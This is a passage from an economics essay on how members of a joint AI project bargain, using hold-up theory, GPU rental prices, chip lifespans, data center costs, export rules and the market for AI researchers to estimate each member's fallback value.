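Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use the Shapley value to study who should own shared assets. In their example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon aboard a yacht and nothing to anyone else. The yacht's skipper is easy to replace. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the tycoon, expects half of the 240, or 120, and learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns it, the skipper would also get a share, so the three would split the 240 equally. The chef would then expect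 only 80 and wouldn't learn the cuisine.

A country with an ordinary engineering workforce could hold the same position in an AI project if it owned the only suitable site. It might lose little by leaving and still reduce what all the other members earn from their contributions.

Hart and Moore also argue that the same party should own assets that are useless without each other. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, the tycoon would need both of them to agree before he could benefit from his own effort, and he would keep a third of what it produced. If the chef owned both, the tycoon would keep half. By this argument, a project would be unwise to let one member own a data center and another own the power station that is its only source of electricity.

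### Contributing in stages

A member that hands over everything at once has nothing left to withhold. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, show how much a member can gain by contributing in installments. They assume the worst case, in which no contract is possible and the buyer can benefit from whatever the seller has built without paying, so a seller that had to build everything first would build nothing.

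In their staged version, the seller invests a little, the buyer sees it and repays the cost, and the seller invests again. After each round, the relationship may end for outside reasons. The buyer pays because the seller would otherwise stop, so no installment can cost more than the buyer expects to gain from later rounds.

Their numerical example matches the one used earlier, in which the joint return is 20 times the square root of the amount spent and the ideal outlay of 100 brings a net gain of 100. Their own figures are a hundredth of these. With a 10 percent chance of breakdown after each round, the best installments are about 20, then 11, then 8, and keep shrinking. The first can't safely be larger, because a buyer that takes the 20 and doesn't pay keeps a return of 90, which is also what it expects on average if it goes on paying.

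The expected net gain is therefore 90. On the same assumptions, a member that invests in one step reaches only 86, even though it can recover 40 percent of its outlay and use that salvage value in bargaining. Staging loses this advantage if breakdown is more likely. In this example, the expected gain from staging falls by one for every percentage point of breakdown risk per round, so it would be 70 at a risk of 30 percent.

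The seller only breaks even in this arrangement, and the buyer keeps the entire gain. Staging gets the investment made, but a member that also wants a good share of the proceeds or a say over the alignment target has to bargain for it separately.

It also needs conditions that an AI project may not meet:

- Nobody can know which installment is the last. The buyer would not pay for a known last installment, so the seller would not make it. The one before would then be the last, and the whole sequence would unravel. Members who expect cooperation to end once they have a sufficiently powerful model would be in this position.
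- The buyer must be able to see each installment, and checking must cost next to nothing. Even a small fixed cost eventually exceeds the gains from the remaining rounds, which again creates a last installment.
- The contribution must be divisible. A member can supply computing power by the month and data in batches, but half a cluster may be too small for the planned training run.

Pitchford and Snyder think a little goodwill could stop the unraveling. People in experiments on similar games often cooperate for several rounds even when they know the game will end. Pitchford and Snyder also point out that staging is common in practice. American governments, for example, buy billions of dollars' worth of construction under contracts that let them stop after any stage.

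The member loses leverage as the work nears completion because it has less left to withhold. Pitchford and Snyder contrast this with a model of venture capital in which each payment gives the investor more collateral, which strengthens its position and allows later payments to be larger. A member of an AI project might get a similar benefit by receiving something it can keep at each stage, such as a copy of the latest model weights.

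Che and Sákovics (2004) show in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* that sufficiently patient parties need not underinvest. The usual model allows one round of investment followed by bargaining, while theirs lets both sides keep investing until they agree on terms. If a member holds back now, the others expect it to invest the missing amount next round, so they can reject a poor offer today and wait. If they are patient, they lose little by waiting, and the member that held back bears nearly the whole cost of its delay instead of passing half of it on to them.

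Each side's share of the finished return must still cover everything it spends. The member in the running example would get 90 from an equal split of 180 after spending 100, so patience alone would not persuade it to join. It would still need an advance payment or a larger agreed share. A government facing an election, or a company short of cash, may also be too impatient for the result to apply. In a companion paper, *Contractual Remedies to the Holdup Problem*, Che and Sákovics find that continued investment also substantially changes what economists had concluded about protective contracts.

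### When both sides have sunk costs

The other members usually commit resources too. They may design their software around a host's cluster or train their staff on a supplier's chips. These investments lower *R* just as the host's construction lowers *S*. Each side can then hurt the other, as the newspaper and the press owner could.

Suppose the member with a salvage value of 40 wants to raise its payoff from 100 to 110. It can do so by finding an outside customer that raises *S* to 60, or by getting the others to commit so deeply that *R* falls from 20 to 0. If the talks fail, the two sides together lose 100 in the first case and 140 in the second. Mutual dependence gives both sides a stronger reason to settle, but it also makes the loss larger if a change of government or an export ban separates them anyway.

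It doesn't prevent underinvestment either. If the project's returns grow with the member's spending and the others', both sides will stop investing too early, even if neither makes a threat.

The two sides can at least take turns investing, so that neither is fully committed while the other is still free. Pitchford and Snyder cite work by Che showing that alternating investments can help when each side's spending benefits the other. A host might build one hall of a data center, wait for the developer to adapt its software to the site, and only then build the next. If each hall costs the host 10, it never has more than 10 at risk that the developer hasn't matched. Taking turns is slower, though, and members racing a rival project may be unwilling to wait.

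## Market and engineering data: what chips and data centers are worth elsewhere

To use the bargaining formulas, a member needs an estimate of its salvage value, *S*. Hardware is the easiest contribution to price because companies rent AI chips by the hour and lease data centers for years at a time, so an owner considering leaving a project can find out roughly what its equipment would earn elsewhere. Those earnings have changed so much since 2024 that any estimate of *S* needs a date.

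### What a chip earns on the open market

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run nearly any AI model. Most of these come from Nvidia. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has the longest price record. The rental prices below come from the consulting firm BCG, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of more than 100 companies in the rental market, and the trading platform Ornn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported Ornn's prices.

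| Date | Rent per H100 per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about $8 | Hourly rate at its peak (BCG) |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) |
| Late 2025 | $1.96 | Hourly rate (BCG) |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) |
| April 2026 | $2.64 | Hourly rate (BCG) |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Hourly cloud rate on Ornn (정) |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rate on Ornn (정) |

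The series don't match exactly, and BCG notes that different indexes can give quite different prices for the same chip on the same day, but the direction is clear enough. Rents fell by about three quarters in under two years and then recovered by more than half. A member that wanted to take its H100s out of a project in late 2025 had a poor outside option. Ten months later it had a much better one, even though its chips were older, and no partner had caused the fall or the recovery.

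According to SemiAnalysis, H100 rents recovered even though the market had expected them to fall as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. Demand from AI agents and image and video generation then exceeded supply, and rising memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

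The market may have turned again. In late November 2026, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from the technology news site The Information, described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips 2026) pointed out that GPU rents still rose over the year as a whole, while the prices that AI companies charge their users plunged. AI companies that earn less from each answer their models give will probably not keep paying more for chips.

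Resale prices are harder to find than rents, so rents are the better guide to *S* for now. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, even a detailed study of AI hardware by the investment firm Research Affiliates contains no series of used-chip prices. IntuitionLabs also warns buyers to check the warranty, since Nvidia publishes no fixed warranty period for data center GPUs. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, has announced contracts that each cover a month's rent for H100 or B200 chips (the B200 is a Blackwell chip). An owner could use these to fix part of its fallback in advance.

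The length of the commitment affects the rent even more than the choice of index does. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data center operators earn per megawatt each year. Contracts of three to six months paid about $40 million, recent three-year contracts at the operator IREN paid over $20 million, and a five-year contract between IREN and Microsoft paid $9.7 million. Building the capacity costs $8.6 to $11.4 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years, so the Microsoft price roughly covers construction. The owner's profit on such terms therefore depends largely on what the equipment is worth after the contract ends.

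Owners accept a lower price on five-year contracts because the long commitment protects them from a fall in the market. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and HSBC put their price at $22 to $50 million per megawatt. That is far more than a five-year customer pays, but the owner has to find a new customer each time one leaves.

### How long a chip lasts

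An owner who plans to sell or re-let chips in the third or fourth year needs to know whether anyone will still want them. The largest cloud companies generally assume in their accounts that chips will be used for five or six years. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* recounts the investor Michael Burry's 2025 argument that they would be obsolete in two or three. Chris Brightman of Research Affiliates takes a similar view, and Fortune (2026) compared buying GPUs on that view to restocking a supermarket. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chips and servers last five to six years, but Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, effective January 2025, citing the faster pace of technology.

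The value of computing equipment after two years depends heavily on its assumed useful life. If a 200-megawatt campus has $5.6 billion of equipment that loses value evenly, the equipment is worth $3.7 billion after two years with a six-year life, $1.9 billion with a three-year life, and nothing with a two-year life.

The main argument that AI chips have a short useful life is that new chips improve quickly. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says the GB200, a Blackwell system, runs models four to five times as fast as the H100. It adds that heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and concludes that chips last much less time than accountants assume. Barclays lowered its earnings forecasts for AI firms by up to 10 percent for the same reason.

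The argument for a long chip life is that a chip no longer suited to training leading models can run finished models for several more years and then do general scientific computing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* calls this a "value cascade" and accepts that it could justify a five- or six-year life, even if a chip stays competitive at the frontier for only one or two. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out chips, has signed contracts running into 2029 for the A100, a chip from 2020. Fortune (2025) mentions a use at the bottom of the cascade, networks that link idle chips in homes, offices and old cryptocurrency servers, though the analysts it cites could not tell how many chips work this way.

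Rents support the longer estimate better than speeds do. If rents were proportional to speed, an H100 would earn a fifth to a quarter of what a Blackwell chip earns. In September 2026 it earned about half, $3.28 against $6.75 for a B200. But that was during a shortage, when customers who couldn't get new chips rented old ones, and a member would be unwise to assume that it will leave during a shortage.

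Blockworks also cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the remaining $4 billion has to cover electricity, staff and interest. The depreciation figure also depends on the disputed chip lifetimes. If chips last three years instead of six, depreciation roughly doubles and exceeds revenue.

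### Why the fallback falls on its own

Chips lose value even when every partner behaves perfectly. Each year leaves a chip with fewer years of use, and each new generation lowers what customers will pay for older ones. Because running costs don't fall with the rent, the owner's margin shrinks faster than the rent does. Suppose an H100 rents for $3.28 an hour and costs its owner $1 an hour in power, space and upkeep. If the rent halves to $1.64, the owner's margin falls 72 percent, from $2.28 to $0.64. If the rent drops below $1, the owner is better off switching the chip off.

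The loss in value also comes early. Suppose a chip nets $10,000 in its first year and 30 percent less each year after that, for five years. Ignoring interest, it earns about $27,700 in total, of which $10,700, or 39 percent, is still to come after two years. Spreading the cost evenly over the five years would leave 60 percent of it on the books at that point.

Such a loss hurts a member in bargaining only if the partners have not already paid for it. Suppose the partners repay the member for the $5.6 billion of equipment in five equal annual payments. After two years they still owe 60 percent of the cost, while the equipment is worth 39 percent. The gap is about $1.2 billion, and with equal bargaining power the partners could keep about $0.6 billion of it by reopening the terms. If they pay a fifth in advance and the rest in five equal annual payments, the gap after two years falls from 21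 percent of the cost to 9 percent. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller AI developers have begun to accept prepayments above 20 percent on contracts of four years or more, which used to be unusual.

A bigger danger is that the fallback tends to be lowest when partners want to renegotiate. A slump in demand for AI cuts both the project's return and the rent that outsiders will pay. The member from the earlier sections has a salvage value of 40 and receives 100 of a joint return of 180. If the return falls to 140 and the salvage value holds, the member gets 80 after renegotiation. If the slump also halves the salvage value, the member gets 70.

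### Custom chips

Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Both do the arithmetic of AI models efficiently, but each needs its own software. TPUs rely on the XLA compiler, and Trainium relies on Amazon's Neuron tools. Developers mostly program Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia's CUDA tools.

A model written in a common framework such as PyTorch or JAX will often run on a different chip after modest changes. Making it run fast takes much longer. Engineers have to rewrite the low-level routines that perform most of the computation. They must also change how they divide the model among thousands of chips, because the new chips are connected in a different pattern. Then they repeat their tests, since small differences in rounding can spoil a long training run. BCG lists custom chips among the things that make switching suppliers costly, and expects prices in such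 cases to depend more on negotiation than on the open market.

Fifty engineers working for six months at $1 million a year each would cost $25 million. Leaving $5.6 billion of equipment idle for three months would cost more, about $280 million, because equipment written off over five years loses about $93 million a month. A member that can rewrite its software while the old chips keep running avoids most of that loss, so six months' notice may be worth more to it than a cash penalty for early termination. Rewriting may also get cheaper if AI continues to lower the cost of writing software.

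Custom chips tie their users to the designer, which may or may not be a member of the project. If Google brought TPUs to a joint project and then left, it could use them for its own models or rent them to cloud customers, so their salvage value to Google would be high. The other members would have software that runs well only on chips they no longer have, which would lower their fallback, *R*. Both effects favor Google. A government that filled its own data center with TPUs would be in a much weaker position, because only Google and companies whose software already runs on TPUs would want the machines. Both of CME Group's planned futures cover Nvidia chips, so an owner of custom chips would have no comparable market for hedging.

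### What a campus costs, and what another tenant could use

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who studies real estate finance at Columbia University, calculates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that a 200-megawatt training campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 million per megawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses a rounder figure of $50 million per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh does not price cooling separately, so the table splits it from the building using a rule of thumb that cooling takes 15 to 20 percent of construction costs.

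| Part of the campus | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage and the network between them | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Building and the electrical equipment inside it | $1.8 billion (estimate) | 22% |
| Cooling | $0.4 billion (estimate) | 5% |
| Power connection: substation, transmission lines, link to the grid | $0.4 billion | 5% |

The power connection is among the cheapest parts and probably keeps its value best. Grid capacity and permits can take several years to obtain, so a site that already has them appeals to almost any AI company. According to BCG, only 1 percent of data center space was vacant in 2026, and customers had committed to 92 percent of new capacity before it was built. In such a market, an owner could sell a connected site for more than it cost.

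Cooling depends much more on who the tenant is. Older server racks drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool them. A rack of modern AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts and needs liquid piped to the chips. *Pop goes the compute?* (Owen, 2026), written by a construction lawyer, cites racks of up to 200 kilowatts. An ordinary cloud company could use a hall built for AI racks, but it would pay little for cooling it doesn't need. A hall built for last year's racks may not suit next year's, and Owen expects some tenants to leave halls that no longer fit their chips. Tom's Hardware gives older infrastructure and limits on power as reasons why old GPUs stay profitable, so a mismatch can even help old hardware.

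The network that joins the chips is worth most to a customer who runs one job across thousands of them. A tenant that runs finished models for many small users could rent the same machines but would get little benefit from the expensive links. Many of these services also need to be close to their users, whereas operators can train models far from any city, wherever power is cheap. The likeliest replacement tenants for a remote campus are therefore other developers that train large models, and there aren't many of them.

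A host can also depend on its builder. Owen describes construction contracts that limit how many changes the contractor must accept before the two sides settle the price. If the host learns halfway through construction that the chips need more cooling, the contractor can stop work on the change and bargain, and the host can do little about the delay. Owen recommends writing likely upgrades into the contract at the start. Owen also gives advice that would raise the host's salvage value directly, such as adding prefabricated modules in stages and agreeing in advance on the price of converting halls to ordinary use if utilization stays below, say, 50 percent. Modules don't suit every project and are hard to fit into an existing large site.

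### Sites too large for anyone else

Even a standard building can leave its owner dependent on a customer if much of its capacity was built for that customer. Williamson called such capacity "dedicated assets," and Fisher Body's expansion for General Motors is an example.

Meta's Hyperion data center will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity, ten times the campus in the table, and Meta is its only tenant. The large contracts that SemiAnalysis tracks are for 50 or 100 megawatts, sometimes more. An owner would need 20 to 40 of them to fill a site of Hyperion's size, and AI developers sign most such contracts. Two gigawatts is about 4 percent of the data center capacity installed in the United States, so offering it all at once would push rents down.

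The owners of Hyperion wrote the contract so that lenders don't need to know what an outside buyer would pay for the site. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta agreed to five successive four-year leases starting in 2029, but it can give up parts of the campus at each renewal. If it does, the venture offers those parts for sale, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum. The lenders still depend on Meta's ability to pay. The interest rate on the debt is at least one percentage point above what Meta would probably pay on ordinary bonds, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest will total more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

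A joint AI project could give its host the same guarantee. Under the surplus formula, each dollar the others promise raises the host's fallback by a dollar and lowers theirs by a dollar, so the host's payoff rises by the full dollar, whatever its bargaining power. In the running example, the member with a salvage value of 20 expected to get 90 for an investment of 100. If the others guaranteed a resale value of 30, it would get 100 and break even. A take-or-pay contract, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, protects the host in a similar way.

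Hosts should also ask what data centers their partners own. Van Nieuwerburgh expects large cloud companies to move work from leased sites to their own when demand falls. A partner with spare data centers at home has a better fallback than one without, and it will probably leave the host's site first.

Members that rent their chips face a smaller version of the same problem. BCG says that a customer who has reserved too much capacity can do little but sell it back to the provider, though that seems to be changing. SemiAnalysis heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers in December who described startups quietly doing the same. Renters get less for their capacity when many sublet at once.

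### Export licenses and location rules

A standard chip has many potential buyers only if the owner is allowed to deal with them. American export rules still apply after a chip's first sale, so moving an advanced AI chip to a third country, or transferring it to a new user in the same country, can require a new US license. Suppose the best bidder for a host's H100s would pay $3.28 an hour but can't get a license, and the best permitted bidder would pay $2. After running costs of $1 an hour, the host's fallback drops from $2.28 an hour to $1, a loss of 56 percent.

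If the United States is a member of the project, it has some control over what other members can do with their chips if they leave, because they may need a US license to resell them. It could refuse a license for sound security reasons and still gain in the bargaining, because the refusal lowers the host's salvage value. A founding agreement that bans members from training models outside the project would also lower that value. A host could protect itself against a license refusal by asking for the license terms on exit, including a list of approved buyers, before it installs the chips.

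These rules can change quickly. In late November 2026 Parekh described US curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Owners there would lose customers. Parekh expects the curbs to free up chips for American developers in the short run, which would also lower rents for owners in the United States.

Some governments and customers require that their data stay in a particular country, and BCG notes that a GPU in Virginia can't simply replace one in Frankfurt. These rules can help a host. If the project needs to process a country's health records within that country, for example, the other members will find the host's data center there hard to replace.

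### Who controls the machines

In the cases so far, the host has owned everything on its site. If another member installs its own chips in the host's building, that member can instead become dependent on the host. On the 200-megawatt campus, the host would have $2.6 billion invested in the building, cooling and power connection, and the chip owner would have $5.6 billion invested in equipment in a foreign country. The host controls the electricity, access to the building and the engineers' visas. The machines may also hold a copy of the model weights, which the host could try to take.

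Suppose the chips are worth $4 billion to their owner if it can take them home. In a dispute, the host blocks their removal and could get $1 billion of use from them. The chip owner's fallback falls by $4 billion and the host's rises by $1 billion, so with equal bargaining power the chip owner's payoff falls by $2.5 billion. The host could get much of this advantage without seizing the chips, by delaying export papers, because the chips lose value every month they sit unused.

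The chip owner has some protection against seizure. Seized chips need spare parts, software updates and people who know how to run them, and suppliers can withhold all three. The owner can encrypt the weights, keep its best models at home and spread its chips over several countries. Seizing the chips would also frighten off other foreign investors. Outright seizure therefore seems unlikely between friendly governments, but a slow permit or a sudden rise in electricity prices is much easier to excuse.

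### Rough fallback values

The table gives rough values two years after purchase. The range for standard chips assumes they lose value evenly over three to six years. The other ranges are judgments based on the evidence above, not market prices.

These data put the fallback value of the 200-megawatt campus at $3.4 to $6.1 billion, against an outlay of $8.2 billion, if other tenants want all of it and can legally use it. Roughly four fifths or more of the loss occurs because the chips age, which would happen under any owner. If other tenants would take only half the campus, the fallback value drops to between $1.7 and $3 billion, and that further loss is partner-specific.

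| Asset | Fallback value, as a share of cost (estimates) | Reason for the loss | Partner-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPUs that the owner may sell or rent freely | 33–67% | Newer chips; fewer working years left | No |
| Standard GPUs abroad under an export license | 0–67% | Aging, and few permitted buyers | Yes, if a member's government grants the license |
| Custom chips that their designer keeps | 33–67% | Aging | No |
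| Custom chips in anyone else's hands | 0–33% | Few others have suitable software | Yes, to the chip's designer |
| Software tuned for custom chips | 0–50% | Rewriting, testing and delay | Yes, to the chip's designer |
| Power connection | 90–100%, or more in a shortage | Fixed location | No |
| Building and electrical equipment | 60–90% | Remote site; layout for dense racks | Mostly no |
| Cooling | 25–75% | Design for one generation of racks | Partly |
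| Capacity beyond what other tenants could fill | 0–50% | Too few buyers of that size | Yes |
| Reserved time on rented chips | 30–90% of the rent still due | Thin resale market | Partly, to the provider |

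## Studies of people and data: what researchers, know-how and datasets are worth elsewhere

A host can look up the rental price of its chips to see what they would earn elsewhere. Leading researchers have a market price too, but the pay goes to them, not to the member that sent them. If a government lends 50 engineers to a joint AI project and then leaves the project, it can't sell or lease them, and some may not come back. Each researcher therefore has two fallback values, one to the researcher and one to the member that sent them.

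### What researchers can earn

Other firms will pay the best-known AI researchers very large sums, whereas Alfred Marshall's head clerk could probably not have earned half his salary elsewhere. According to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), Meta agreed to pay Matt Deitke, aged 24, $250 million over four years. It reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief denied this, but Entrepreneur reported that eight OpenAI researchers had joined Meta by the end of June 2025.

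Only a few people get offers like these. Fortune (2025) put the pay of a research scientist at Meta between $305,000 and $581,000, before stock options and bonuses that can double or triple it. In China, an ordinary AI researcher at a large company now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), twice as much as a year earlier, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (智能涌现, 36Kr). Even these ordinary salaries are higher than what most governments pay their scientists.

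Researchers also move often, and mostly between direct competitors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki Data's analysis of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left in 2025, but its headcount has been more than doubling each year, and a fast-growing lab would have a high ratio even if many people left.

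Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years and OpenAI 67 percent, according to figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, cited in Fortune (2025). If a joint project kept its staff at those rates every two years, between 37 and 57 percent of the original staff would remain after five years.

The wider job market shows the same mobility. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced job moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. Of the tenth of US firms most central to the flow of AI workers, 73 percent stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent of the equivalent firms for other workers. AI hiring also became more concentrated, as the tenth of firms that hired most took 73 percent of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010.

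The study identifies AI workers by keywords in their job descriptions, so it includes many people who have never trained a large model. It also excludes moves between regions, such as from a European company to an American one, which a European government would probably worry about most.

This suggests that AI researchers are not very partner-specific. The most specialized may still be use-specific, because few employers can afford to train large models from scratch. A headhunter told 36Kr that about 200 people in China could lead such work. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still pay for it.

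### Deals that buy a team

Since 2024 large technology companies have often hired the best people from a start-up and paid to license its technology, without buying the company. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, explains that this avoids the delay of an antitrust review. She argues that the license fee mainly buys off investors who might otherwise sue, and that the license is worth much less without the engineers. After Google licensed Character.AI's technology, people working on AI there told the Wall Street Journal they didn't know what Google would do with it.

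Nvidia has done three such deals. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* describes the August 2026 deal with Poolside, which built AI models for writing code.

| Hirer and start-up | Date | Payment | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all staff left; investors got 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | Not stated | Investors recovered the $414 million they had put in |
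| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Several key staff left |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Investors valued what remained at $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| Nvidia, Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | 109 staff got job offers; the three founders stayed |

Groq gives a rough idea of what a company is worth after its top engineers leave. If the $20 billion and the $3.5 billion add up to the value of the whole company, about 15 percent of that value stayed behind. The other 85 percent may overstate what the engineers were worth, since Nvidia also got a license and might have paid extra to weaken a competitor. US Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia about the deal's effect on competition.

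The start-ups received money because the companies hiring their staff wanted their consent. Inflection's $650 million included $30 million for waiving its legal rights over the mass hiring. A government that lends scientists to a project has no such rights unless the founding agreement creates them. It could ask for a set fee for each scientist the project or another member hires permanently. The fee would be much easier to agree on before anyone has moved.

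Even a very large payment doesn't guarantee that a researcher will stay. Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, who became one of the leaders of the Gemini models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after the deal.

Poolside's history also suggests that a skilled team is worth less without enough chips. Poolside told investors in a letter that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster, and that this was why it stopped building leading models. A country whose researchers come home to a small national cluster may likewise get much less from them than a big lab would.

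### When lent staff do not come home

Suppose a government contributes a team of researchers. The team would be worth *S* = 40 to the government at home, and the other members would have *R* = 20 without it. As in the running example, the project returns 180 and the sides have equal bargaining power, so the government gets 100.

Now suppose the other members permanently hire half the team. The government's fallback drops to 20. If the people who moved are worth as much to their new employers as they were to the government, the others' fallback rises to 40, and the government gets 20 + ½(120) = 80. It loses 20, the full value of the people who moved, and would lose the same amount with any bargaining share, because the others' fallback rises by exactly as much as its own falls. The loss combines the effects of stranding and transfer.

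If the researchers instead leave for a company outside the project, *S* falls but *R* does not rise, and the government gets 90. The government should therefore worry more about losing researchers to its partners than to other companies. Partners are also better placed to recruit them, because they work beside the government's staff and know who is good.

The government can ask its partners not to recruit the people it lends, though competition law limits such promises between employers. It can also rotate staff home before they settle, but the project then loses some continuity. Lending only part of a group might be the simplest protection, since the rest can train replacements.

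### Non-compete clauses and secrecy

A non-compete clause stops an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. It makes an otherwise mobile researcher partner-specific for as long as it lasts, and how enforceable it is depends on where the project employs people. California prohibits nearly all of these clauses, while Florida strengthened them in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Non-competes and restrictive covenants*. The Federal Trade Commission's attempt to ban them nationally has ended. Washington State will prohibit nearly all of them from June 30, 2027 (Boyle, 2026, *Restrictive covenants*).

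In Britain, courts enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable. TechSpot reported that DeepMind's clauses often lasted six months for people working on its Gemini models and a year for some senior researchers, some of whom stayed on full pay. A former employee quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* suggested that employers would not want to sign someone who could only start in a year.

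This may change. In October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate against non-compete clauses (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). The month before, twenty founders had signed an open letter that complained of these clauses and of long notice periods, according to Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. Lawyers cited in Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* thought the Budget that followed gave employers little clarity about the plan.

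A non-compete can help or hurt a member, depending on who employs the researchers. If the member employs the researchers it lends, the clause helps it get them back. If the project employs them, the clause could keep them out of the member's own AI program for a year after the member leaves.

A secure project, run under rules like those for weapons research, would restrict its staff far more. Americans with access to classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life. A researcher who spends four years on such a project may have no papers to show and can't describe the work to a new employer, who has to guess how good it was. The researcher may also have to avoid particular methods, but still takes general judgment to the new job, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, because nobody can separate it from the secrets.

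Direct evidence on secure AI projects is lacking, and the nearest comparison involves milder restrictions. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, as reported in 2025, and Zeki's researchers think its stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. Current and former staff also told Nolan about rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, so the rules were probably only one cause of any loss of appeal.

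Secrecy would make it harder for outside companies to poach a member's staff, but it would also limit what those staff can do for the member after it leaves the project. The government that classifies the work would decide whether returning engineers may use it at home, much as a government that controls export licenses decides where chips may go. A member can ask at the start for a written right to use, in its own secure programs, what its staff learn.

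### What is unwritten, and how long it lasts

Chinese engineers call the knowledge behind a successful model its "recipe", which covers model size, the mixture of data, the order of training stages and many small tricks. 36Kr compares this knowledge to that of the early semiconductor industry, where companies could not fully describe in patents how to get high yields from a production line. A complete experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million), so someone who remembers which approaches failed can save an employer more than a year's salary with one piece of advice.

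This knowledge spreads when people change jobs. According to 36Kr, Zhou Chang, who had worked on training multimodal models at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in late 2024 and quickly improved its multimodal models, which later became the basis of its video generator, Seedance. Some knowledge moves earlier, when candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews. These stories come from people in the industry and can't show how much of the improvement Zhou caused.

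A lab's secrets don't stay valuable for long, as several figures suggest:

- DeepMind's embargo on sensitive papers is six months.
- Its non-compete clauses run from six months to a year.
- Models with publicly available weights trail the best closed models by six to twelve months, according to research from 2024 and 2025 that *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites.

These figures measure different things, and the length of a non-compete also depends on what a court will accept. Still, they fit the idea that a new method is worth most in its first six months and much less after about a year.

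Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, a member that left with today's methods and learned nothing new would need nearly three times as much computing power as an up-to-date developer after one year, and eight times as much after two. The estimate averages over many kinds of improvement and ends in 2023, so the present rate could be quite different. A departing member would also learn from what others publish.

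When know-how spreads quickly, teaching it reduces a member's payoff by less. In the earlier example, a lesson cut the member's payoff from 100 to 75. If half of the lesson would have reached the others anyway by the time of the dispute, the member would have received only 87.5 without teaching, so the lesson reduced its payoff by 12.5 instead of 25. For the same reason, a member that waits too long to sell its know-how may find that its partners already have it.

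### If AI does more of the research

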